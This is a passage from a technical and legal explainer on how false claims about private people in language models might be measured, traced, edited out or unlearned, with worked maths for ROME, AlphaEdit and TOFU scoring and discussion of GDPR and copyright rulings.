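A large enough autoencoder will probably have a feature for a famous person, and a developer could watch or suppress that feature. It almost certainly would not have one for Holmen, because autoencoders learn features that help to describe a great deal of text, and one with a feature for every private citizen would have to be enormous.

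A developer can also test for a particular attribute. If a linear measurement can detect "basketball" in the activity after an athlete's name, a similar one might detect "convicted of a crime" after Bernklau's. Building it would take many examples of convicted and unconvicted people, and it would have to distinguish people who committed crimes from people who wrote about them, which Copilot failed to do. It would also detect only the attribute it was built for. Another limit is Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal activity reflects whether a model is recalling a claim, not whether the claim is true.

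An attribution graph could be the most helpful of these tools once a false answer is known. For the accusation against Bernklau, it might show features for court reporting and for his name leading to features for child abuse. But each graph covers one answer to one question, so the same accusation in German or in a short biography would need another graph. Che and Li found that a feature can force a behaviour without normally causing it, which is a reason not to read too much into any one feature. None of these tools can take a name and return a list of everything the model would state about that person.

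### Measuring associations from outside

If running a model is the only way to find out what it has learned about a person, one can at least run it systematically. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, called WikiMem. It has more than 5,000 sentence templates for expressing 243 properties that the public database Wikidata records about people, such as occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of".

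The test compares the true value with about 100 others. For a biologist called Jane Doe, the model receives "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", "Jane Doe's profession is nurse" and so on, and the program calculates how probable the model finds each sentence. The raw probabilities would be misleading, since nurses are more common than biologists and some names sound as if they belong to a certain country. Staufer therefore corrects the score. If L is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, h the person's name and v the value, then

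score(h, v) = [L(h₀, v) − L(h, v)] − α × average of [L(h₀, v) − L(h′, v)]

where h₀ is a generic subject such as "this person", and h′ stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe". Staufer sets α to 1. The generic subject then cancels out, and the score compares the real name directly with its scrambled versions.

In an invented example, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 5 per cent after both "Jane Doe" and the scrambled names, so its score is 0. If "biologist" gets 2 per cent after the real name but only 0.5 per cent after the scrambled ones, its score is ln(2/0.5), or about 1.4. "Biologist" scores higher, even though the model gives "nurse" a higher probability, because the real name changes only the probability of "biologist". A second measure compares the highest-scoring candidate's lead with the usual gaps between candidates.

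Staufer tested 15 models on the occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known and half less so. Each fact came in eleven phrasings. By a strict count, which rejects a fact if any phrasing fails, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about the others. By a lenient count, which accepts a fact if any phrasing succeeds, the figure for the well-known people was above 80 per cent. Many associations therefore appear in some wordings and not in others, so a single test question is weak evidence that a correction is complete. By the strict count, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised no facts about 3 of the 100 lesser-known people, while Mistral-Small-24B had memorised none about 46.

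Staufer looked for true facts, but one could enter a false one as a candidate in the same way. This should work well for a wrong place of birth but is less straightforward for Holmen. One could test whether "murder" ranks first under "convicted of", but if all the candidates are crimes, one of them has to rank first even for a man with no convictions, so the size of the lead would be better evidence. The method also requires a specific claim to test and access to the model's probabilities. ChatGPT does not show its users these probabilities, although researchers can reconstruct them through some programming interfaces. Staufer left commercial models, and people who are not in Wikidata, to future work.

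### Looking for the documents behind an answer

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training documents made an answer likely. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but repeating this for billions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, based on how each document would have shifted the weights. Google DeepMind named them as one alternative to deciphering neurons because they address why a model gives an answer rather than how.

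Attribution requires both the weights and the training text, so only OpenAI could do it for ChatGPT. Unlike the exact-match search OpenAI described to the Irish regulator, an influence estimate starts from the false answer and could in principle find a page that spells the name differently or leaves it out.

The cause of the error determines what attribution can find. If Schrems's wrong date came from a web page, that page should rank high, and OpenAI could remove it before training the next model. For the accusation against Bernklau, the highest-ranking documents would probably be his own court reports, all of them accurate. For a fabrication, no document contains the claim, but the method would still produce a ranking, because every answer depends on some training text. In Holmen's case it might list reports of Norwegian murder trials, news of drowned children and pages about Trondheim,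 each true of somebody or something else. Such a list would not give OpenAI a page to delete, but it could help establish the cause, since a single report that matched the whole story would point to conflation.

### Whether a model contains what it can produce

The GDPR's right to correction concerns personal data, so it matters legally whether a model that produces a false statement also contains it. Saying that a model contains what it produces is much more accurate for some outputs than for others.

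It fits memorised text best. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and got recognisable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in its training text. On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court (LG München I) held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. It found them too long and complex to have come out by chance.

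OpenAI had argued that the weights only reflect patterns learned from the whole of the training text, but the court considered this irrelevant. It did not require GEMA to identify a separate record in the model, and compared the weights to a type of JPEG file in which information about the picture is scattered throughout. It also left open exactly how memorisation works. It was enough that the lyrics were in the model in a form that allowed them to be reproduced by asking simple questions. The case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court on appeal.

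The idea of a stored copy fits derivable facts less well. Suppose no training text states that Schrems founded an organisation in the capital of Austria. A model can still produce that sentence from three others: Schrems founded noyb, noyb is in Vienna, and Vienna is the capital of Austria. It may do so every time, which makes the sentence as easy to extract as a lyric, even though it isn't a copy of any training text. False statements can arise in the same way. A model with the wrong year of birth for someone will also give the wrong age, and if only the age is suppressed, the model can work it out again from the year.

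The word "contain" has almost no clear meaning when the claim is a fabrication. Before Holmen asked his question, the model already gave some small probability to the story about him, as it did to countless other continuations. If any probability were enough, the model would contain every sentence that anyone could write, including a true account of Holmen's life. If only a high probability counted, the model would contain any stable guess, such as a wrong birthday that it gives nine times out of ten, even though the guess was never in the training text. It would not contain a story that changes with every attempt.

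According to Staufer, the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark took the view that language models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data in their weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed in December 2024. It stated that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and that a developer must assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used.

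The Hamburg and Danish description of the weights is broadly right, but their conclusion does not follow from it. The model in the Munich case also held the lyrics only as statistical relationships, yet it reproduced them when prompted. However, that judgment concerns copyright and does not settle what counts as personal data. Its method of proof would also be hard to apply to personal facts, because a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a whole song by chance but would guess a birthday correctly about once in 365 attempts.

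The Board's test is closer to something measurable, but Staufer's results show that it needs to specify how many phrasings must succeed. The same model had memorised either 39 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the facts about the same well-known people, depending on that number. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be the legally relevant one, because data that come out in only one phrasing are still accessible to anyone who happens to use it.

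What someone in Holmen's position can ask OpenAI to correct depends on how this dispute is resolved. On the Hamburg and Danish view, he has no claim against the weights but can still object to what ChatGPT writes, because a false sentence about a named man is personal data however it was produced. On the Board's view, he might have a claim against the model itself if it produced the false story reliably enough. Even if he won that claim, OpenAI would still have to work out which weights to change. The Munich court ordered the company to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models, with a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, but did not specify how to remove a song from the weights.

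## Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model so that it gives a chosen new answer about one fact. Several research groups have found ways to work out which weights to change, without retraining the model. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Max Schrems", "date of birth" and a date. An edit replaces only the object.

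Three measures of success have become standard. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation is the share after which it gives the new answer to rewordings of that question. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is the share of other facts that stay unchanged. Efficacy and generalisation partly measure whether a correction is complete, and specificity partly measures whether it is selective. None of them measures whether a correction lasts, though some studies test a model again after further edits.

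The usual tests are more lenient than a person with a complaint would want. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 test cases, for ROME, the editing method based on causal tracing. An edit passes if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It could pass with a probability of 3 per cent for the right date of birth and 2 per cent for the wrong one, although the model would still usually give some other date. The edits in CounterFact insert falsehoods, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A model rarely gives such an answer without being edited, so it is easier to see whether the edit had an effect.

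### How ROME calculates an edit

ROME changes one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. It treats part of that layer as a grid of weights, W, that turns a key into a value. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v is the layer's output at that point. To find k, ROME places the name after each of 50 short random texts, runs the model on them and averages the activity. To find v, it searches for an output that makes the new answer probable while changing what the model writes after "[name] is a" as little as possible.

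The remaining task is to find new weights W′ that turn k into v and otherwise stay close to what the layer did before. Let K hold the keys that the layer already handles and V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. If W is the best fit to those pairs, then

WC = VKᵀ

Now add the condition W′k = v. The standard method for minimising an error under a condition (Lagrange multipliers) gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

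where L is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, and therefore, because C is symmetric,

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k = v gives

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the output the developer wants and the current output. The term (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much of the change each key receives. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model handles, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

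### What happens to a namesake

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The person's key is k = (1, 0), so the layer's output for this person is also (1, 0). Let that output stand for the wrong date of birth and v = (0, 1) for the right one. Then

L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀk) = (0 − 1, 1 − 0) / 1 = (−1, 1)

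The new matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended.

Suppose a namesake has the key (0.9, 0.436), which has the same length as k and points in nearly the same direction. The edit changes the layer's output for the namesake from (0.9, 0.436) to (0, 0.9 + 0.436) = (0, 1.336), and the model would now state the first person's date of birth as the namesake's. A third person with the key (0, 1), at right angles to k, keeps the output (0, 1). In this example, the edit changes each person's output by L multiplied by the overlap between that person's key and k, which is 0.9 for the namesake and 0 for the third person.

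In a real edit, C reduces the damage to keys that are common in the Wikipedia sample. Suppose the namesake is famous, so that C = I + 9nnᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and n is the namesake's key. By the same formula, the edit then passes about a third of the change to the namesake instead of 90 per cent. A private namesake hardly appears on Wikipedia, so they probably get little of this protection.

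Real keys consist of thousands of numbers, so the keys of two unrelated names should overlap much less than in two dimensions. People with exactly the same name are a harder case, because a model processing a name can use only the text that comes before it. In "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT", the description comes too late to affect the key, so an edit for one Wei Zhang may well change the model's answers about every Wei Zhang.

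*CounterFact* does not test this, because its specificity questions concern subjects that share the old answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for instance, the test checks whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. ROME reduced GPT-2 XL's share of right answers on these questions only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reduced it to 40.4 per cent. But *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that the side effects of edits come mainly from closeness in the model's internal space. That closeness need not match what people consider related, so two strangers with similar names could well be close.

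### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit the damage

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, the successor to ROME, which spreads the change over several layers and calculates it for many facts at once. Its formula balances the error on the new facts against the error on existing ones, which reduces damage to the existing facts but doesn't rule it out.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a stricter condition. They take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collect their keys in a matrix K₀, and restrict the update Δ to directions at right angles to all those keys. They do this by multiplying Δ by a projection matrix P, which gives

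(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If the directions are exactly at right angles, the layer's output for the protected facts stays the same, however large the update is. In practice, they are only approximately at right angles.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit could protect the namesake by changing W only along (−0.436, 0.9), which is at right angles to the namesake's key. If the edit must still turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) exactly, the update must be about 2.3 times as large as before. The namesake's output stays at (0.9, 0.436), but the third person's output changes from (0, 1) to about (2.06, −1.06). A real model has far more directions to choose from, so this side effect should be much smaller. However, AlphaEdit guarantees protection only for keys in the sample, and a private person's namesakes are unlikely to be among them.

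### Rewordings and related facts

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, such as Schrems's age when his date of birth changes. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these further changes and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them.

Edits also work in only one direction. Changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" with MEMIT takes one edit for that sentence and another for "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Similarly, an edit might stop a model from falsely saying that Martin Bernklau abused children when someone asks what he did, but the model might still name him when someone asks which German journalist abused children.

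Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested edits to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. After edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new fact 96.5 per cent of the time when asked in the original wording and 63.2 per cent of the time when the question was reworded. On questions that required combining the new fact with an older one, such as who a new prime minister's wife is, it was right only 4.3 per cent of the time. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, even its success rate on the original wording fell to 17.5 per cent. ROME and MEMIT did worse. This weakness is serious because many current models reason step by step by default.

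Most of these experiments insert a fact without checking whether the model had it wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that before any edit, Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37 and 61 per cent of the questions in three common test sets. They therefore built a test set, HalluEditBench, from errors that models actually make. They collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata, kept those with a single right answer, and used them to question three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model gave more than 12,000 wrong answers. The researchers selected about 2,000 of these per model and tried to correct them with seven methods.

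One form of fine-tuning, which had scored close to 100 per cent on the older test sets, corrected only about 60 per cent of the errors in two of the models. Reworded questions were a bigger problem. Before editing, a model often answered one version of a question wrongly and another correctly. After an edit, accuracy on the other versions rose only slightly or fell, except with a method that puts the right fact into the prompt without changing the weights. With several methods, trying to correct a date of birth could therefore make some answers about it worse.

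### How much of the success came from the tests

Near-perfect scores for editing also depend on how researchers check the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, made one edit for each and then let the model answer freely. Six methods corrected 38.5 per cent of the errors on average, compared with the roughly 96 per cent reported in earlier work. ROME corrected 58.5 per cent, while a method called GRACE corrected only 1.2 per cent.

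Two practices in the older tests explain most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the right beginning of the answer. If the right date is "14 March 1985", the program feeds in "14" before it checks whether "March" comes next, even if the model would have started with "3". The other is cutting off the answer at the length of the right one. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Some answers repeated the right name over and over, while others added something false after it. One edited model correctly gave 1 April as the date when April Fools' Day ends at noon, then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

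For a person whose biography a model gets wrong, what the model writes after a corrected fact matters as much as the correction. Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model then wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. They acknowledge that even a successfully edited model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false.

### Damage to true statements about the same person

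Yang and colleagues found that a single edit had little effect on unrelated questions, such as when a clock tower in London was built. Huang and colleagues found a larger effect on other questions about the edited subject. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fewer than 40 per cent of those answers stayed the same after edits with ROME, MEMIT and most of the other methods.

The test closest to a correction request comes from Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* They collected 2,178 documented opinions of 261 American public figures and edited models to reverse them one at a time. They were studying how easily editing could be used for propaganda, but the side effects matter for corrections too. They scored each answer 2 if it stated the person's opinion with consistent evidence, 1 if it stated the opinion without such evidence,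 and 0 otherwise. After a single edit with ROME, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 1.73 to 0.08 on the same person's other opinions, and from 1.74 to 0.75 on other people's opinions on the same issue.

This probably happens because ROME's key depends on the person's name and not on the question, so the new value affects the layer's output for every question about that person. ROME protects other facts about the person only through its check on "[name] is a". An edit to Schrems's date of birth could therefore disturb what the model writes about his court cases. The damage might be smaller than in this experiment, because a corrected date of birth contradicts far less of what the model has learned about a person than a politician's reversed opinion does.

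Reversing a person's opinion in the weights did not remove the evidence of the old one either. After one edit, Mistral generated the claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, followed by a description of a bill she had co-authored to ban assault weapons. In the same way, a model might output that Bernklau was a court reporter and still generate a description of his supposed crimes.

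### Many edits in a row

A developer that edits weights for one person will have to do the same for others, and each person may need several edits to cover rewordings and reversed questions. Early methods broke down quickly when given that many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model first loses earlier edits and other facts gradually, then suddenly stops working. The gradual phase lasted longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

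Fang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. ZsRE is an older set of test questions.

| Llama 3 8B, per cent | Before editing | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, efficacy | 8 | 64 | 66 | 99 |
| CounterFact, generalisation | 11 | 61 | 65 | 94 |
| CounterFact, specificity | 89 | 49 | 52 | 68 |
| ZsRE, efficacy | 37 | 2 | 35 | 94 |

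CounterFact compares only two answers, so a model that picks at random scores 50 per cent. ROME's 64 per cent is therefore close to failure, and its 2 per cent on ZsRE confirms this. AlphaEdit does far better, but its specificity also falls by more than 20 points.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity. They then continued to 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit remained stable up to about 3,000, but at 5,000 its efficacy was between 48 and 50 per cent in all four models they tested, no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy had recovered to 98 per cent, which they could not explain. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless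 ones. Edited models often wrote incoherent text after as few as 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing method or an error in the published code was the cause.

When models answer freely, editing breaks down after fewer edits. In Yang and colleagues' test, simple fine-tuning of one layer still gave the right answer in 40.5 per cent of cases after 1,000 successive edits, but the other methods averaged 9.3 per cent. Making all the edits in one batch helped MEMIT, but no method they tried with batches reached 30 per cent for 1,000 edits. They also edited 100 facts in five groups of 20 and found that each new group weakened the earlier ones, so a correction about one person could undo an earlier correction about another.

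*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models collapse after many successive edits. Any grid of weights is a sum of simple components, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the strongest components, which held 5 per cent of the total strength, preserved about 63 per cent of the model's score on general language tests. Small disturbances to these components did the most harm. Over 2,000 edits with MEMIT, their directions slowly rotated until they were almost at right angles to the original ones, and the model collapsed at about the same time.

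Their remedy, REVIVE, removes every part of an update that involves one of the strongest directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT still reached 83 per cent on ZsRE after 10,000 edits, a large improvement over the collapse at 2,000. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with up to 20,000 edits. However, the scores come from standard editing tests, so Yang and colleagues' criticism of such tests may apply here too.

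### The case for editing

Editing one fact takes very little compute compared with training a new model, and a single edit seems to do little harm to general abilities. Cao and colleagues found no loss in arithmetic or common-sense reasoning after single edits with a modified version of ROME. Two newer approaches avoid some of the problems described above.

One method leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) train a small extra network to produce a new internal representation of each edited person or thing. When a name on the list of edits appears in a question, the system replaces the model's representation with the new one. They also train the network to preserve other facts about the same subject. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits at once to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and report that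 both models kept their general abilities. The original weights don't change, so a developer can undo all the edits by switching off the extra network.

This method restores something like a database record, because the system now consults a list of names. It matches names by approximate spelling so that it also recognises misspellings. "Jon Smith" could therefore trigger an edit meant for "John Smith", and people with identical names would certainly share an edit.

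Gao and colleagues change how the model behaves without any such list, by training it on more than a single sentence. They first have another model write a short background story that explains the new fact. The model then generates questions that require combining the new fact with older ones, and answers them using the story. They then train a small set of added weights so that the model gives the same answers without the story. On realistic changes, such as a new chief executive, Qwen3-32B then answered 93.8 per cent of the questions that combined facts correctly, compared with 4.3 per cent for AlphaEdit. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 97.0 to 90.4 per cent. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B.

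The new officeholders in this test were invented, so the models could not have encountered them in training. This is encouraging for private individuals. The method could also suit Bernklau, because a story could explain that he only reported on the trials, but nobody seems to have tested it on a case like his. The method worked less well on implausible changes. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes labelled the new information "fictional" and returned to its old answer. Training on the full reasoning largely solved this. Gao and colleagues also report that the model sometimes applied a new fact where it did not belong.

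### When there is no true value to insert

All these methods need a replacement for the false answer. For Schrems it is his real date of birth, and for Bernklau it is his role as a reporter. For Holmen there is no murder to attribute to the right person and no real prison sentence to replace the 21 years.

A developer could still edit the model to produce "no crime" after "Arve Hjalmar Holmen was convicted of". ROME could be used for this, because its formula needs only a target text. But the user had asked who Holmen was, and a model that completes one sentence correctly may still repeat the false story in reply to that question. The edit might also affect every answer about him, as the results for politicians suggest. A question about where he lives could then lead the model to mention that he has no convictions, which is true but not something most people would want included in a short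 description of them.

Using "unknown" as the target creates a different problem. "Holmen's date of birth is unknown" is false, since he and the Norwegian authorities know it. A developer could instead make the target a reply that the system has no reliable information about him. The edit would have to produce that reply for every question about Holmen, because a model that no longer generates a false murder claim can still generate a false claim of fraud. This may be acceptable for a private man, but it would suppress true information about a namesake with a public career. The method would then remove a person from the model's answers instead of correcting a fact.

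The third possibility is to insert true facts about Holmen, such as his occupation, but that does not stop the model from guessing the rest.

Published success rates are weak evidence about any of these options. HalluEditBench includes only questions with exactly one right answer, and Cao and colleagues left out politicians' positions that their source listed as neutral or "no opinion". A fabrication may also have no fixed old answer to compare with the edited one. If a model generates a different story about Holmen each time, an edit can count as a success by making one story less probable than "no crime", even though the model can still generate the others.

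### Editing in commercial systems

It is unclear whether any of this would work in the models behind ChatGPT. The experiments described here used models with at most 70 billion weights, which anyone can download. Results do not always carry over from one model to another, even among small ones. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, AlphaEdit reached 99.8 per cent efficacy on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 per cent with Google's Gemma 2 2B. They suspect the cause is an extra step in Gemma's layers that rescales the edited output, which breaks an assumption in the formula. OpenAI does not publish enough detail about the design of its current models for outsiders to check for such obstacles.

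Only OpenAI could make the edit. It described using web searches and a blocklist to the Canadian regulators as its measures for correction requests, which suggests but does not prove that it does not edit weights for this purpose. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for maintaining them.

An edit does not carry over to the next generation of models, so OpenAI would also have to keep a list of the facts it has corrected, and recalculate and retest every edit for each new model.

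## Making a model forget a person

For someone like Holmen, there is no right answer to put in place of the false one, so he might ask OpenAI to remove him from the model altogether. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training. Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write this goal as

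p(answer | question) after unlearning = p(answer | question) after training on the retain set only

### Retraining and its cost

Exact unlearning achieves this goal by definition. The developer deletes the forget set and trains a new model from scratch, so the deleted pages have no influence on the new weights.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the retraining needed to delete data from a model. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote. Each model receives its part in slices, and the developer saves a copy after every slice. To delete a page, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models, starting from the last copy saved before training on that page. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for programs that sort data into classes. It suits language models poorly because a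 model trained on a twentieth of the text would write much worse, and deleting a person whose name appears in several parts would require retraining several models.

Retraining a large language model often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks of computation, according to *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025). Approximate unlearning, which alters the existing weights, is much cheaper. The method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) took less than three seconds per fact on one processor for a model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, removing twenty facts about one person would take about a minute and cost about 5 cents, assuming the processor rents for 3 dollars an hour. Unlearning would cost more for a commercial model, but still far less than retraining.

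The comparison is less one-sided if the developer waits. OpenAI trains each generation of models from scratch anyway, so it could collect removal requests and delete the pages before the next run, with almost no extra computation. The person would have to put up with the old model until then. OpenAI would also have to find the pages, which is difficult with its exact-match search, and any it missed would still influence the new model.

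### How approximate methods change the weights

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Training measures the model's loss on a passage, which is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then works out the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the weights w raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along g instead:

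training: w → w − ηg

gradient ascent: w → w + ηg

Here η is a small step size. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure can keep raising it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The loss is 0.7 when p is one half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million. The procedure also changes weights that the model uses for all other text, which can damage its other answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of a model that had perfect scores for forgetting the material but answered every question with "always always always".

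Most later methods add a second term to preserve the model's other behaviour. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on examples from the retain set. Another variant penalises the model when its predictions on retained examples differ from the original model's.

Preference-based methods train the model to favour some answers over others. One version makes "I don't know" the favoured answer to each question in the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) specifies only the answer to avoid, and it pushes the model away from that answer less strongly as the answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. According to *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), this slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes.

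Entity-level editing adapts the formulas that MEMIT uses for single facts to everything a model has learned about an entity, meaning a person or thing. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) take facts about a person from Wikidata, turn them into sentences and reword them. For each sentence, they look for a change in the model's internal activity that leads to an answer such as "unknown". If these changes are calculated separately, they can conflict and leave some facts intact. Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE) therefore penalises each change's difference from the average of the earlier ones, then calculates one joint update to the weights. The method needed about 70 sentences per person and ran on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

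### The fictional authors of TOFU

To test whether unlearning has worked, researchers need to compare the result with a model that never learned the information, but they can't retrain a commercial model for every experiment. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and fine-tuned small models on this text. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since no earlier text mentions them, a copy fine-tuned without the ones to be forgotten is a true reference model, and it takes little compute to make. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto test for unlearning in language models.

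TOFU gives two main scores. The first, forget quality, starts from a ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes historical fiction. If a model gives that answer a probability of 0.5 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.2. For a model that never encountered her, romance is about as likely as historical fiction, so the ratio should be near 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the reference model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models had the same distribution. If it is below 0.05, the difference is statistically significant and the unlearning has failed.

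A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and one may still exist. The test is more likely to miss a difference when the forget set is small, because two authors supply 40 questions and twenty supply 400.

The second score, model utility, combines nine measurements on the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

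In 2024, Maini and colleagues tried four methods of making a model forget two authors, and none reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some did with more authors, but the models became unusable. Results have improved a good deal since. Cong and colleagues had Llama 2 7B forget 20 authors. Gradient ascent scored about zero for both forget quality and utility, while their own method, EASE, scored 0.65 for forget quality and 0.64 for utility. The aim is to match the reference model, whose utility was 0.57, so a higher utility is not necessarily better.

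EASE leaves the main model's weights unchanged and trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and similar retained examples, the other on those retained examples alone. For each possible next token, it subtracts the first helper's score from the main model's and adds back part of the second's. The developer has to run both helpers for every answer, and the main model's weights still contain whatever it learned about the person.

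### Results for real people

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 real people, including Jackie Chan and Bruce Lee, removing the model's knowledge of one person at a time. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B. Scores in the first column should fall, and the others should stay the same.

| Llama 3 8B | Questions about the person | Closely related facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
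| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| Training to decline | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

CAE removed the most knowledge about the person and left general knowledge almost untouched, though the score on a reasoning test fell from 42.3 to 38.7. It did more damage to facts about related subjects, where the score fell by 18.5 points. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten people to forget, CAE reduced the score for facts about them from 66.2 to 12.4, and the score for related facts from 72.0 to 48.1.

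Han and colleagues also removed five people one after another and found that the earlier removals held. But scores could also fall for people who had not yet been removed. The score for one of them, a subject called Warren, fell from 0.85 to 0.26 after the removal of three others, the last of them Jackie Chan.

These are famous people with long Wikidata entries. A private person has no such entry, but the developer may not need one. In a further test, CAE worked about as well with sentences that ChatGPT had written. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports that gradient ascent worked almost equally well whether the statements in the forget set were all true, all false or mixed. The results probably depended on how well the statements matched the patterns the model had learned. If that holds for private people, a developer could build a forget set from the model's own false answers.

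### Why similar facts suffer

Sondej and Yang found that making a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also made it unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84 per cent as strongly. A procedure that only has to make "Paris" less probable can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also weaken what the model has learned about capitals, or about which kind of word follows "is".

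The calculation shows why the second fact suffers. For one token, the update to a grid of weights is the product of two lists of numbers: the activity a that enters the layer and the gradient g that comes back from the output. The similarity of two such updates, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore

cos(update₁, update₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

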